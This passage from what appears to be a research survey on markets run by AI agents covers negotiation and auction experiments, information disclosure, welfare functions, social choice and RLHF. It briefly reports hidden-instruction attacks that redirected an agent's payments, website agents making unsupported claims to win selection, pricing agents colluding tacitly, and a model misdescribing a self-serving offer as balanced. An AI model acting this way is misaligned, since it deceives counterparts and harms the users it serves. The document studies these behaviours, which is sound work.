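The employees also ranked ten books themselves, to test how well each agent understood its owner. On average, the agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, but an agent choosing between two books would still pick the one its owner liked less 39% of the time.

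Suppose two people have to share two books, and each prefers a different one. If each agent is right 61% of the time, independently of the other, there are three possible results:

- In 37% of cases both agents are right, and each person gets the better book.
- In 15% both are wrong, so they happily agree to give each person the worse book.
- In the remaining 48% both agents want the same book, although their owners don't.

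Better negotiation wouldn't fix the 15%, because neither agent detects a problem with the deal. An auction wouldn't either, since an agent can only bid its estimate of what a book is worth to its owner.

Anthropic found that the agents in the full market traded well, but that the market also fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about their owners. When the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model affected how an agent fared in negotiations more than the instructions did. This is stronger evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because here the researchers changed the instructions themselves. However, if an agent has its owner's preferences wrong, a stronger model will only make it better at pursuing a book the owner doesn't want.

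### When exact values ruin an auction

Agents in the book market needed to know more about their own owners. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the effect of knowing more about the other side, using ten models in three kinds of market. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own gain and changed only what it knew about the others. Madmon and Tennenholtz's platform withheld information on purpose, and these experiments test whether doing so can help with real models.

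One of the markets was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, simultaneously and with no revisions. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The program stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price.

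Suppose that the agents first know only the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs, and then learn the exact numbers:

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Bid and asking price, order known | Bid and asking price, numbers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 80 and 30: trade | 55 and 45: trade |
| 80 | 30 | 70 and 40: trade | 50 and 60: no trade |
| 70 | 40 | 60 and 50: trade | 45 and 65: no trade |

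When buyers and sellers know only the order, all three pairs trade and gain 70 + 50 + 30 = 150. When they know the numbers, each buyer sees how little a seller could accept and each seller sees how much a buyer could pay. They all push for more, so only one pair trades and the total gain falls to 70, or 47% of the maximum.

Erdogan and colleagues ran 30 such markets for each model and measured how much of the maximum gain the agents achieved:

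| Model | Order known | Exact numbers known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The Opus and Grok agents still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and would have reached more than 99% of the maximum if every profitable pair had traded. The loss came from the prices. With exact numbers, sellers on all ten models asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The loss was greatest where the trades were most valuable. When even the least valuable of the worthwhile trades had a wide margin, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades, probably because there was more to bargain over.

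Mixing models didn't help. In all six pairings that Erdogan and colleagues tried, exact numbers lowered the result, by between 4.9 and 14.6 points.

Letting each agent name a price only once probably made the losses worse. In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that programs bidding at random achieved nearly all the available gains in a double auction, as long as they couldn't trade at a loss. The programs could keep bidding until a deal went through, so a greedy price delayed a trade but didn't prevent it. An obvious next experiment would be to give the language models a second round of bids.

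### When exact values help

The results were more mixed when the agents could talk. In a trading game, two agents exchanged quantities of two resources and could send up to eight messages between them. Some agents knew only which resource the other side preferred, while others knew exactly how much the other side valued each unit.

When the models learned the exact values, GPT-6 Sol's share of the maximum gain fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 97.2% to 88.4%. But GPT-6 Luna's rose from 68.9% to 79.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. The models that were already near the maximum had little left to discover, so the exact values mainly helped them demand more. The weaker models needed the information to find good trades.

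Erdogan and colleagues counted "extractive" counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain while lowering both the other side's gain and the total gain. In markets where the second agent had more scope to make them, GPT-6 Sol's average number of extractive counteroffers per negotiation rose from 0.63 to 1.50. The second agent's gain grew by 11.1 points and the first agent's shrank by 22.5. GPT-5.1 called one counteroffer more balanced, although it raised GPT-5.1's share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and the two reached a fairer deal.

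With ten resources instead of two, exact values led to larger total gains for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's result rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Many real contracts have more than two terms, so the auction results don't justify a general rule that platforms should withhold information from agents.

A platform can also give the exact values to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tested a version of the trading game in which a mediator proposed the exchange with the largest total it could find, and either side could refuse. With full information, this led to nearly the best possible total. Agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with less information, which supports the view that rules matter. However, the mediator had no reason to divide the gains evenly, because its goal was to maximize the total.

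### More deals and less equal ones

In their third kind of market, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of one item. Every deal on a given item creates the same total gain, so the only questions are whether they agree and who gets what. Erdogan and colleagues scored the result with a version of the Nash function:

score = 4 × (v − p) × (p − c) / (v − c)²

Here v is the item's value to the buyer, c its cost to the seller and p the price. An even split scores 1, and no deal scores 0. If v is 80 and c is 40, a price of 60 scores 1 and a price of 75 scores 0.44.

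When agents running on Grok 4.7 could exchange six messages, telling them the exact value and cost raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 80% to 100%. The average score among the deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, equivalent to a split of about 96 to 4. Full information was better by the sum of utilities, because every worthwhile trade happened, but far worse by the product, a decline that a platform would miss if it counted only completed deals.

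Who got the larger share depended heavily on who made the opening offer. With full information, Grok sellers got 98.7% of the gain on average when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer did.

For several other models, allowing more messages made deals much fairer, even though the agents were just as selfish. With full information, the average score among GPT-6 Sol's deals rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.24 to 0.92. With only two messages, one side makes an offer and the other must accept or reject it, so a seller that knows the buyer's limit can ask for a price close to that limit. A longer exchange lets the other side object.

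These markets are all small and artificial, and Erdogan and colleagues chose them to bring out particular features of trading. The margins of error reflect differences between markets, not how much a model's answer varies when given the same prompt twice.

### Search, quick offers and manipulation

Agents can trade only with businesses they find. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for a business, such as a restaurant, ask for offers and pay. The best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but only when the search worked ideally. Their results got much worse as the market grew.

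All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. This made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. If the first offer is worth 5 to a customer and a later one 12, the customer loses 7 by not waiting. Over time, businesses would have a reason to spend money on fast replies instead of good service. A platform could remove the advantage of replying first by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. Some agents might favour the offer at the top, but a business couldn't get that place by being fast.

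The researchers also had businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents, for instance with fake credentials or hidden instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attempts, while hidden instructions could get GPT-4o to send its payments to the dishonest business. Both models are old, so these results are weak evidence of how easily current models can be fooled, but they show that a customer's protection can depend entirely on which model the customer uses.

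### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was an early demonstration that pricing agents based on language models can keep prices and profits above competitive levels without being told to collude. The agents set prices for rival sellers over many rounds and soon reached these higher levels. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The analysis suggested that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

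Expecting a rival to match a price cut can be enough to keep prices up without any agreement. If the rival would match today's cut tomorrow, the seller gains extra sales for only a day, while the lower price lasts much longer. A patient agent therefore doesn't cut its price.

Suppose an item costs sellers 4 to supply. Fifty buyers would pay up to 12 for it, and another fifty up to 7.

| Price | Items sold | Sellers' gain | Buyers' gain | Total |
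|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| 11 | 50 | 350 | 50 | 400 |

The higher price moves money from buyers to sellers, but it also prevents fifty worthwhile sales, which is why the total falls by 150.

The cooperation between sellers in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* suggests that the problem persists in later models, at least with some prompts. Market designers face a tradeoff in deciding whether to make every price visible. Doing so makes it easier for buyers to shop around, but it also lets a seller's agent respond to a rival's price cut, which it couldn't do without seeing the cut.

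### A hundred websites competing to be chosen

*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of a market with and without a designed rule. It introduces WildRegistry, a simulation in which a user's search agent must decide which websites to ask before it sees any of their documents, using only a short profile that each website writes about itself.

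The simulation contains 100 websites with about 18.4 million documents and replays 9,771 requests from six months of real search traffic. The documents never change. Ten of the websites have agents that can rewrite their profiles after each day, while the other 90 profiles stay fixed. A rewriting agent sees only its own history. It can leave the profile alone, add claims that its past results support, or add unsupported claims. Its goal is exposure, meaning that the final answer cites its documents and places them prominently.

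After 60 active days, the websites that rewrote their profiles had 48.6% more exposure than they would have had if no profile had changed, and the quality of the search agent's selections was 1.25 points lower. The profiles hardly changed over the last 20 days, so the market had settled close to an equilibrium that was bad for users.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a document with a relevance grade of 3, the highest, accounts for 40% of an answer. A rewritten profile then persuades the search agent to ask another website, whose document has a grade of 1. The new website gains 0.4 in exposure and the old one loses 0.4. The relevance of the answer changes by

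0.4 × (1 − 3) = −0.8

The website that wins the place gets the full 0.4 as long as the answer cites its document, however poor that document is. The loss in relevance is an externality because the website bears none of it, so a more capable rewriting agent would have no reason to avoid causing it.

### Paying attention to what websites delivered

Guo and colleagues repair this market with a rule they call Delivery-Evidence Credit. It works much like a reference from a previous customer. For each request, the platform goes through these steps:

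1. It looks through its records for similar earlier requests. Each record lists which websites the search agent asked, what they returned and which of their documents the answer cited.
2. If the answer to one of those requests cited a website's documents, and at least one of the titles is also relevant to the new request, the platform adds that request and the cited titles to the website's profile. This is the "credit".
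3. The search agent chooses websites from the profiles, now with this evidence attached.
4. The platform drops a chosen website from this request if it has revised its profile, the search agent has already picked it at least twice for similar requests, and no answer cited it on those occasions. It can fill one of the freed places with the next website on the search agent's list that has been useful before.
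5. The chosen websites return documents, the search agent writes its answer, and the platform records the result for the next day.

A gardening website might falsely claim to cover plumbing. It may win a few plumbing requests, but answers won't cite its documents if they aren't useful. After two failures, the platform drops the website from similar requests, and its agent stops collecting experience that seems to justify the claim. A website with good plumbing pages gets citations, which also provide evidence that helps it win again. The rule reduces the reward for false claims without restricting what websites write or requiring the platform to judge every claim in advance.

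With this rule, the selections were better than in the market where no profile changed, and the rewriting websites kept most of their extra exposure. The share of unsupported claims fell by 43.8%. Every agent in the main experiment ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash, with and without the rule, so this is good evidence that the rule caused the difference.

It would probably put new websites at a disadvantage, because they have no record and so get no credit, unlike their established competitors. Citations are also only a proxy for usefulness. The documents are fixed in the simulation, but real websites could also rewrite them to appeal to the agent that chooses what to cite.

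### What the welfare gain adds up

Guo and colleagues report that the rule produces a "welfare gain" of 2.01 points. Welfare here consists of the relevance of the answers users get and the exposure of the ten websites that rewrite their profiles. Combining these into a single score requires deciding how much exposure is worth one point of relevance, and a user who only wants good answers would give exposure no weight.

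The score leaves out the other 90 websites. Within any answer that cites sources, the websites' shares of exposure add up to one, so whatever one website gains, others lose. If the score counted all 100 websites equally, these gains and losses would cancel out, leaving only the effect on users. The rule would still score higher because it improved the selections, but some of the 2.01 points may be exposure that moved from the omitted websites.

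There may be a reason to reward websites that keep their profiles up to date. Someone who counts such updates as welfare should say so, since a website that left an honest profile unchanged did nothing wrong.

### Rules, agents or missing information

One way to find the source of a failure is to ask what change would remove it. In the market for websites, a new selection rule removed the failure while the agents and documents stayed the same. The unequal splits between GPT-6 Sol's agents also mostly disappeared when the rules allowed more messages. High prices set by sellers' agents are a similar case, because each agent does what its owner wants and the harm comes from what the market rewards.

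Taking the first offer is a fault in the agents, though a platform could work around it. The worse prices that Haiku got for its users also reflect a fault in the agent. In the book market, the agents traded well but lacked information about their owners. The double auctions are harder to classify because, although exact values caused the losses, the size of the loss depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 lost about 30 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than 2. A designer deciding how much to reveal therefore also needs to know which models will be trading.

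None of these results support the prediction that capable agents need no rules. They also don't show that rules are usually necessary, because researchers tend to build markets in which something interesting can go wrong. The market for employees' belongings had hardly any rules and worked well enough for most participants.

That market also had favorable conditions. The traders were volunteers from the same company, which also made all the agents, and most items were cheap. Strangers with more money at stake might give their agents very different instructions, and a company could tune its agents to exploit a competitor's. The simulations can include hostile agents, but they leave out most of what deters real businesses from misbehaving, such as lawsuits, damaged reputations and lost customers. They also run for a fixed time with a fixed set of participants, so they can't show whether owners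 would stay in a market once its rules began to cost them money.

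## Whose welfare counts, and how it can be measured

When Erdogan and colleagues gave Grok's negotiating agents full information, the agents made every worthwhile deal, but one side took nearly all the gains. Whether that was an improvement depends on the welfare function, so a designer who wants to maximise welfare still has to decide how to combine people's utilities, whose utilities to include and how to measure them.

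### Three verdicts on two outcomes

Suppose a platform can choose between two rules for a pair of stakeholders. One rule gives them utilities of 9 and 1, and the other gives them 4.5 each.

| Welfare function | Score of (9, 1) | Score of (4.5, 4.5) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 9 | (9, 1) |
| Product | 9 | 20.25 | (4.5, 4.5) |
| Minimum | 1 | 4.5 | (4.5, 4.5) |

A designer can choose a welfare function by asking how much total utility they would give up for equality. If one outcome gives two stakeholders utilities of 9 and 1, an equal outcome has a higher sum only if each stakeholder gets more than 5. It has a higher product if each gets more than 3, and a higher minimum if each gets more than 1. A designer who would accept 4 each in place of 9 and 1, but not 2 each, should use something like the product.

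Weighting the second stakeholder's utility more than 9/7 (about 1.29) times as heavily as the first's reverses the ranking by sum and makes (4.5, 4.5) the better outcome. Equal weights are also a value judgement, as Rosenfeld and Xu point out.

### Putting different people on one scale

The scores assume that a 9 means the same for both stakeholders. But a utility function only has to describe one person's choices, and it describes them equally well if somebody multiplies all its numbers by 10 or adds 10 to each. Here is what happens if only the second stakeholder's numbers change in this way:

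| Change to the second stakeholder's scale | Outcomes to compare | Better by sum | Better by product | Better by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 1) and (4.5, 4.5) | First | Second | Second |
| Multiply by 10 | (9, 10) and (4.5, 45) | Second | Second | First |
| Add 10 | (9, 11) and (4.5, 14.5) | First | First | First |

The stakeholders' preferences stay the same, yet each function's ranking reverses at least once. The sum works only if the two scales share a unit, and the product works only if each scale has a meaningful zero. The minimum works only if the same number represents the same level of welfare on both scales. In a negotiation, zero can represent having no deal, which makes the product a natural choice. The shared unit that the sum requires is harder to find.

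Welfare can be measured by how much people would pay for something, which discourages exaggeration because they may have to pay what they claim. But this measure favours the rich. Suppose one computing slot is left, and a person with $100,000 would pay $40 for it while a person with $10,000 would pay $10. An auction gives it to the richer person. If an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to somebody with a tenth of the wealth, as is commonly assumed, the slot is worth two and a half times as much to the poorer person. Korinek and Balwit point out more generally that a welfare function that only adds up consumption ignores how it is distributed.

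A platform could instead give everyone the same number of tokens, which can't be bought with money. This removes the advantage of wealth, but a person with ten urgent jobs would get no more tokens than a person with one.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A designer could try to avoid comparing utilities by asking people only to rank the options. Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has a price. He looked for a method of combining rankings that meets four conditions:

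- It works whatever the individual rankings are.
- It ranks all the options consistently, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If everybody prefers A to B, it puts A above B.
- Its order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, the only methods that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a set of 23 rankings that shows the difficulty. Suppose they come from 23 owners choosing how to ration the shared tool:

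| Number of owners | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fee | Lottery | Queue |
| 4 | Fee | Queue | Lottery |
| 9 | Lottery | Queue | Fee |
| 4 | Queue | Fee | Lottery |
| 2 | Queue | Lottery | Fee |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. The queue wins with 25 points, against 24 for the lottery and 20 for the fee. An instant runoff eliminates the queue, which has the fewest first places, and the fee then beats the lottery by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer the fee to the lottery, the lottery to the queue and the queue to the fee. The method drops the narrowest of these majorities, which is the one for the fee over the lottery, so the lottery wins.

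The Borda result also violates Arrow's fourth condition. If the platform removed the fee as an option, the lottery would beat the queue by 13 to 10, even though no owner had changed how they ranked the two.

Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone, so it doesn't show that social welfare is meaningless. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way to avoid its result is to use richer information than rankings. For example, if utilities are comparable between people, adding them up satisfies Arrow's other conditions without a dictator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, rankings are easier to defend as the basis for a vote than for a planner's judgement of what is best for society. The economist Amartya Sen argued that such a planner may need more than rankings.

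Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even with enough information to compare both the levels and the gains of people's welfare, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues. Korinek and Balwit suggest settling for a partial ranking. If nearly everyone agrees that A is better than B and C, an AI system can choose A without anyone having to rank B against C.

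### Whose utilities go into the total

Before combining utilities, the designer has to decide whose to include. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which covers only the operator's goals, from social alignment, which covers everyone the system affects. They add that social alignment can be defined for groups of different sizes. An AI system that helps one company win customers from another may be aligned with the interests of all the first company's workers, shareholders and suppliers, and still harm the rival.

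Countries usually permit the harm that competition does to rival sellers, because competition tends to benefit consumers. If a platform required consent from every affected party, an established seller could block a better one. So a designer may have to count the rival's losses in total welfare without giving the rival a veto. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so a designer who includes more people will get fewer clear instructions from them.

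Some of those affected cannot speak for themselves. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals might need somebody to represent their interests. Future users cannot speak for themselves either, and leaving them out can change which plan is best. In Huang and colleagues' fishing game, five agents that take a total of 50 tons every month catch 600 tons in a year and leave a healthy lake. If only that year's catch counts, the agents should take all 100 tons in the lake in the last month, which raises the year's total to 650 tons but leaves no fish for future users.

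Cassel and colleagues leave open whether the agents themselves have any welfare to count. If they do, a designer would need to decide how to count copies. An owner can start a thousand copies of an agent, and if each one counted as a party, that owner's wishes would outweigh everyone else's. Social choice theorists call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Until there is better evidence about the agents' welfare, counting each of their stakeholders once seems safer.

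### Asking people what they prefer

Developers usually learn what people want from a language model by showing them two answers and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard reward model, given unlimited data and no constraints on the scores it can assign, ranks answers exactly as a voting method called the Borda count would. Developers who use RLHF are therefore, in effect, combining people's preferences by a voting method, whether or not they have thought about which one.

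Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer a cautious negotiating agent and 40 prefer a bold one. If all users care equally, the cautious agent produces more total utility. But if each of the 60 would gain 1 unit of utility from getting their preferred agent and each of the 40 would gain 5, the bold agent is better by 200 units to 60. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so the designer could not work out which agent to choose by collecting more of them.

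Halpern and colleagues describe some remedies. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals enough to optimise any welfare function, because it shows which preferences go together. The time people take to answer can also indicate how much they care.

Another weakness of practical reward models is that they calculate every score with the same parameters, so raising one answer's score changes others. The model that fits the data best overall can therefore score answer B above answer A even if everyone prefers A. Unanimous agreement is rare, but the same error may occur when agreement is weaker.

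Agents can also infer preferences from a conversation, as Claude did in Project Swap, where 61% of its comparisons between books matched the person's own. Inference saves people time, but errors in the inferred preferences carry over into the total welfare calculated from them.

### Putting the question to a vote

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and easier for people to accept. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks each set of answers instead of the usual single person, and developers combine the jurors' rankings by an explicit rule before training the reward model.

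The choice of rule affects whether people answer honestly. If three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first person can pull it down to 4 by claiming a rating of 0. The median stays at 6 however low a rating she gives, so she gains nothing by lying. But every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

Near-identical options can also change the result of a vote. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split 26% to 26% and the Indian restaurant wins. The Borda count is also vulnerable to this problem, which matters more for AI than for choosing a restaurant because a language model can produce any number of slightly different answers.

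Several replies question whether voting produces good values. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that a legitimate process doesn't guarantee good norms. It adds that, in practice, aligning AI to aggregate preferences means aligning it to the preferences of whoever the developer paid for feedback. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) says that people who defend democratic methods by their results must show that these methods lead to better decisions, and that leaving decisions to experts would not bring the same benefits.

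Both objections are fair, but developers who use RLHF already combine the preferences of the people they sample. Replacing their hidden rule with an explicit voting rule would at least let critics see how those preferences are combined. Some developers have also experimented with wider public input. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded ten teams to explore ways for people to take part, and an Anthropic experiment found that a constitution written by the public can be at least as legitimate as one written by developers. This finding does not show that a public constitution leads to better decisions.

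### A rule designed to win votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that used votes to design an economic rule. Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, players divided their coins between a private account and a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule then determined how much each player got back.

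If the rule splits the fund equally, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 coins, although the group gets 1.6. Each player therefore does better by keeping the coin. Paying everyone 1.6 times their own contribution removes this problem but preserves any initial inequality. A third rule pays players according to the share of their own coins they contribute, so somebody who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as somebody who gives 10 out of 10.

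Suppose one player starts each round with 10 coins and the others with 2 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows to 25.6 coins. Under the equal split and the third rule, each player gets 6.4. The richest player would have had 10 by keeping all her coins, so under the third rule she has good reason not to contribute. In the experiment, the richest players' contributions under that rule did not rise over time, while the poorer players learned to contribute.

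Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the rule on new groups of people, who each played under two rules and voted on which to use again.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
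| 1.6 times each player's contribution | 60.8% |
| Payment by share of own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Decisions by trained people | 63.3% |

The AI's rule was similar to the third rival, except that it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When starting wealth was most unequal, people liked the two rules about equally. The human decision-makers were 61 former players who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won, so they are a reasonable comparison, though not experts.

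The rule does not show what a society should want. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for votes can favour a majority at a minority's expense. They also describe the method as a research tool and reject leaving policy decisions to AI.

More recent related work involves language models. In Karten and colleagues' simulation (2025), workers voted for the tax planner, and the majority problem appeared immediately in a society of three. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues covers research on applying voting theory to the training of language models and on using those models to help people make group decisions.

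### Talking before deciding

Voting records people's existing preferences, while deliberation lets them change their minds. Halpern and colleagues mention the Habermas Machine, in which a language model drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Generative social choice uses language models to propose principles that no participant had listed as an option. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, so that a small group can represent everyone affected.

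Deliberation could reveal reasons that bids and votes leave out. Two owners may both call their jobs urgent, one because a patient is waiting for a result and the other because a newsletter goes out at noon. If they have to explain why, the second owner might let the first go ahead. But owners might also invent better reasons, and articulate people have an advantage in discussion. Deliberation is also far too slow for pricing individual jobs. A group could more sensibly deliberate about the rules or the welfare function and leave the agents to trade within them.

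### Critics of preferences and totals

A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to measure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that what people choose reflects addiction, social pressure and passing fads as well as their values. For example, when a user wants meaningful connection, the recommendation system records this as engagement, the company as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue, so the final figure reflects very little of what the user wanted.

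Economists have tried to correct for this, for instance by leaving out choices that people make because of an addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to leave out requires a view about what is good for people, which can't be derived from their preferences. They also object that a ranking of preferences leaves out the reasons for them. A disagreement about free speech then looks like a difference in taste, although each side might change its mind after hearing the other's arguments.

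Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why people value something and how their values fit together, but they concede that these models are still mostly theoretical. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which all the relevant stakeholders would negotiate. A negotiating agent might be free to seek a good price but not to lie about a rival offer. It would be easier to check whether the agent followed this standard than whether it raised total utility. However, such a standard gives little guidance on who should get the last computing slot.

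Rights limit what an agent may do to raise total welfare, however carefully the designer measures it. Suppose an agent could publish one person's medical record, reducing her utility by 9 and giving 1,000 curious people 0.01 each. The sum rises by 1, but most people would say the agent should not publish the record. Korinek and Balwit note that welfare functions usually depend only on outcomes and may miss moral considerations of this kind. They see rights as a way to record what a society agrees on while leaving other choices open.

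Rights can conflict even with the modest principle that a change everybody prefers is an improvement. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* discusses Sen's proof of this. Suppose an AI agent could read the mailbox of either Ann or her colleague Ben. Ann would prefer it to read neither, but would rather it read hers than Ben's, because Ben's contains confidential files. Ben wants it to read one of them, preferably Ann's.

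If Ann and Ben each control whether the agent can read their own mailbox, Ann keeps hers closed and Ben opens his. But both would prefer the agent to read Ann's instead of Ben's. They could agree to swap, but once Ben closed his mailbox, Ann would want to close hers too. A binding contract would solve this if people are allowed to sign away the right to control their mailbox. That may be acceptable for a single mailbox, but a designer might reasonably refuse to let people sell their privacy permanently.

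### What happens when agents pursue the measure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Nearly every measure of welfare is a proxy, something that usually goes along with welfare but is not the same thing. The harder a system optimises the proxy, the more the proxy's flaws matter.

RLHF provides a simple calculation. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

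new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a model initially gives a good answer and a bad one equally often, and the reward model mistakenly scores the bad one 0.1 higher. With this same error, the optimised model gives the bad answer 52.5% of the time if β is 1, 73% if β is 10, and more than 99% if β is 50.

Koster and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a second redistribution rule. They trained it like the first, but on simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When starting wealth was unequal, the rule paid mainly the three poorer players, which should have been a good way to win a majority. When people played the game, the richest player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank and the poorer players lost out too. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained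 on human behaviour.

When everybody started with the same wealth, the two rules did about equally well. The simulated votes were therefore a good enough proxy in this easy case, but they failed where the rule could gain most by exploiting differences between simulated and real players.

### Limits, several scores and regular revision

Designers can require that nobody ends up worse off, as Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest. This avoids comparing one person's gain with another's loss, but what it allows depends on the starting point. If two stakeholders get nothing without a deal, payoffs of (9, 1) and (4.5, 4.5) both meet the requirement. If (9, 1) is already in place, the first stakeholder can block any more equal split that gives them less than 9. The requirement therefore works best for new arrangements, where nobody has an established advantage to protect.

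Designers can also report several measures instead of a single score, which makes it easier to catch an agent that raises one measure by damaging another. Koster and colleagues plotted total earnings under each rule next to a measure of inequality, so readers can see how much lower total earnings are under a more equal rule. Rosenfeld and Xu want learning systems to offer planners a range of efficient policies, meaning those under which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Somebody still has to choose among these policies, and who has the authority to do that is a separate problem.

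The remaining answer is to make the rules revisable. Koster and colleagues repeatedly tested their rule on new people, used the results to improve the simulated players, and trained the rule again. Edelman and colleagues complain that regulation often takes years to catch up with technology, so it makes sense to set review dates in advance. But constant revision is no better, because people need time to respond to a rule before anyone can judge it, as Karten and colleagues' tax simulation showed.

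## Who would run such a system, and why others would join it

A company that runs a market for AI agents chooses its prices, its search results and who gets in. It usually earns money from fees, commissions or advertising, which can lead it to make choices that aren't best for everyone in the market. Suppose it sells access to a finished dataset, which costs nothing to copy. One buyer values access at 10 and another at 4.

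| Price | Buyers served | Revenue | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The company earns more at a price of 10, so the second buyer goes without, although serving that buyer would cost nothing. The company could charge the first buyer 10 and the second 4. That would bring the total to 14, but the company would keep all of it and would have to know what each buyer is willing to pay.

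An operator that cares about welfare still has to cover its costs. If the dataset costs 9 to maintain, charging each of its two users 4 brings in only 8, and the service closes even though it is worth 14 to them. To keep it open, the operator would need a subsidy of 1 or a separate price for each user, such as 6 and 3.

Commissions cause a similar conflict. Suppose a platform can send a customer to one of two sellers. The first seller's offer is worth 8 to her and earns the platform a commission of 1, while the second's is worth 5 to her and earns the platform 2. If the platform sends her to the second seller, it earns 1 more, but she gets 3 less and doesn't see the better offer.

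### Planned markets and accidental ones

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect a vast economy of agents to emerge whether or not anybody plans it. They describe such economies by whether somebody designed them or they grew up by themselves as people adopted agents, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. They think the world is heading for an unplanned and highly permeable one.

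They worry about crashes that happen too fast for people to stop, such as the 2010 "flash crash", which they say is thought to have been caused by trading algorithms. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites a more careful finding, that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. A planned agent market could have its own currency, with limits on exchanging it for dollars, so that a crash inside the market would spread less easily. The market couldn't be completely sealed off, because agents that never trade with the outside world are of little use.

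Tomašev and colleagues would give every user in such a market the same budget of virtual currency, which the users' agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considers a division fair if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

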